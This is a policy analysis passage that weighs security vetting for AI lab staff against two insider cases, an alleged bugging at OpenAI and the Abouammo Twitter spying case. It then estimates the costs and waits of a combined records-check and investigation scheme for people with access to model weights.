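A security risk assessment (SRA) would probably have approved the man accused in the OpenAI bugging case. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had been a permanent resident since 2020, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked at Meta for five years. The nationality bar exempts permanent residents and applies only to countries on the State Department's terrorism list, which does not include Saudi Arabia. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) could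 have restricted him only if a federal agency already suspected him of something.

A rule requiring clearances would have excluded him, but only because he was not a US citizen, and it would have excluded every other permanent resident too. His lawyer said he had a naturalisation interview scheduled for 6 November, so he might have been able to apply for a clearance within months.

A review of foreign contacts would have had more evidence to consider. A venture capital firm in Riyadh lists Alfozan as a partner, and he said on a podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia after gaining experience in the United States. It is unclear whether he had the role when OpenAI hired him. Such ties would have justified questioning him and perhaps limiting what he could see, but they are common among people who have built careers in two countries. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 people in the scenario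 were foreign nationals and a quarter of those 4,000 had similar ties. Reviewers would flag 1,000 people, nearly all of them harmless, and refusing them all would damage the labs far more than a 45-day wait.

The alleged contacts with the ministry came more than a year after he was hired, so a slower check in 2025 could not have found them. OpenAI's security team found the recorder on 30 September 2026, and the company says it used AI to identify the person responsible. An alert on his alleged searches with an internal AI tool might have warned the company earlier, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

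An older case has the same timing. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, began work at Twitter in 2013. Prosecutors said that a Saudi official gave him a watch worth about $20,000 in London in 2014, and that he started looking up a critic of the Saudi royal family about a week later, according to Gizmodo's *Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying for Saudi Arabia*. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. A citizenship rule would not have excluded him, and a check at hiring would have come too early. A later review of his finances might have found the payments he received, which the complaint put at roughly $300,000 in total.

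Two cases cannot show how often vetting works. The public record does not show what checks OpenAI ran on Alfozan, what they found, or whether any agency already had concerns about him. Nobody can count the spies whom vetting deterred from applying, or those who were never caught. There is also no public measure of how many people a full clearance investigation would stop at an AI lab after they had passed a records check. A lab would need that number to judge whether the full investigation is worth the extra 198 days.

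### A combination for 10,000 people

The remedies work better together than alone. Suppose the labs halve the number of people with weight access to 1,000, which leaves 9,000 with research access. Everyone takes a records check. People with weight access also undergo an investigation as thorough as that for a top secret clearance, and Congress opens this investigation to foreign nationals. The labs review everyone else's foreign contacts. Workers keep their approval when they change employers, which reduces new cases in the first year from 6,500 to 6,000.

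| Group | Existing staff | New cases in the first year | Wait before a new hire gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight access | 1,000 | 600 | 243 days |
| Research access | 9,000 | 5,400 | 45 days |
| Already approved at another lab | – | 500 | 2 days |

If existing staff file in stages over 12 months, the records unit must finish 1,333 cases a month (833 existing staff and 500 hires). It would need 19 to 24 people to do this at BRAG's 2003 rates. The unit would start with the 1,000 people who have access to model weights and finish their cases in about five weeks.

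The government would spend about $15 million in the first year: $4.3 million on records checks, $10 million on full investigations and $0.9 million on continuous vetting. Top secret investigations for everyone would cost $104 million. The labs would spend roughly another $15 million on contact reviews if each review cost $1,056, the price of an extra DCSA interview.

Waiting would cost the labs about $340 million if each hire's work is worth $3,500 a day and the wait blocks half the work of hires with weight access and a tenth of the work of research hires. If all 6,500 hires waited 243 days with half their work blocked, it would cost $2.8 billion. Part of the saving comes from halving the number of hires with weight access from 2,000 to 1,000. Without that cut, the delay would cost about $590 million, so a lab should compare the difference of about $250 million with the cost of rebuilding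 its systems.

The combination leaves two gaps. Existing staff keep their access while they wait, so some researchers would work for a year before anyone checked their records. The 1,000 people who can copy the weights would pass a records check early but work for about eight months before their full investigations finished. Barring them until then could stop the labs from running their own models.

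Labs would probably also press for new hires who need access to model weights to start early. Letting them start after 45 days would save another $208 million a year, but at any time about 325 people would be able to copy the weights before investigators had finished vetting them.
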